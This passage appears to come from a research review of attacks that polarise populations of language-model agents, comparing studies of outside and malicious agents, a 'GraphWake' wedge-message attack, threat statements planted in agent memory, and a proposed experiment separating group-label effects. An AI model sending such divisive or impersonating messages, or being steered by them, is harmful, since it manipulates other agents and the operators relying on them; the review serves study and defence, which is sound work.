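
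Even without this insider, the three agents already failed more often than they succeeded. Failing to agree on a number also doesn't mean that they had formed sides or distrusted each other. As a defence, training the honest agents on examples of the attack largely removed its effect. An operator could therefore use simulated attacks to prepare agents, though that training might not help against other kinds of messages.

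### How close these studies come to wedge messages

The studies differ in how much they share with a wedge message from a rival society:

| Study | Group identity used | Source of the influence | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bu and colleagues | None, only shared opinions | Outside accounts | More disagreement |
| Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues | None, only shared opinions | Members under an attacker's control | More disagreement |
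| Seckin and colleagues | Supporters and opponents of a belief | One conversation partner | Greater difference in warmth, more stated willingness to use violence |
| Nasim and Fay | None, though some networks had two communities | Two outside campaigns | Less disagreement |
| Chen and colleagues | None | Extremist members | Shift to one extreme, less cooperation |
| Olejnik and colleagues | None | Outside accounts | Wider spread of opinion, by a preset formula |
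| Ju and colleagues | None | One malicious member | Fewer agreements |

Only Bu and colleagues showed that outside messages increased disagreement among agents that responded in their own words, and they didn't measure hostility. Seckin and colleagues came closer to measuring hostility, but they studied conversations between two agents, so there was no population to divide.

Adding group labels to the GraphWake attack might make it stronger or weaker. In the virtual town, threat statements planted in agents' memory increased attacks on the other group, so a message that created the same fear could be dangerous. But the models Soffer and colleagues tested were less likely to follow a wrong majority from an out-group, so agents might also discount messages from a society they recognise as foreign. The sender could try to pose as an insider, or send invitations instead of arguments. Invitations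 drew some agents away from their groups in the experiments on group histories.

A limited search of preprints found no experiment that varies both group bias and outside messages, or that sets one society of agents against another. Wang and colleagues come closest by combining a test of group bias with an attacker, but the attacker edits agents' profiles and memories directly instead of persuading them.

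The missing experiment needs at least four conditions. Agents would see group labels or not, and would receive either wedge messages or neutral messages of the same length from outside. The contribution of group identity would then be:

extra effect of labels = (division with wedge messages − division with neutral messages, labels visible) − (the same difference, labels hidden)

Suppose wedge messages raise the camp index from 0.14 to 0.26 when labels are visible, and from 0.13 to 0.20 when they are hidden. The messages add 0.12 with visible labels and 0.07 with hidden ones, so visible labels increase their effect by 0.05. If visible labels raised the index by the same amount with or without wedge messages, the labels would be dividing the agents but not helping the outsider.

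A test for hostility would also have to let the agents harm members of the other group in ways that leave the agents themselves worse off. In a contest between two societies, one society would then send its own messages in place of the researchers' fixed ones, and could see what works and try again. The other could check claims, warn its members or stop listening.
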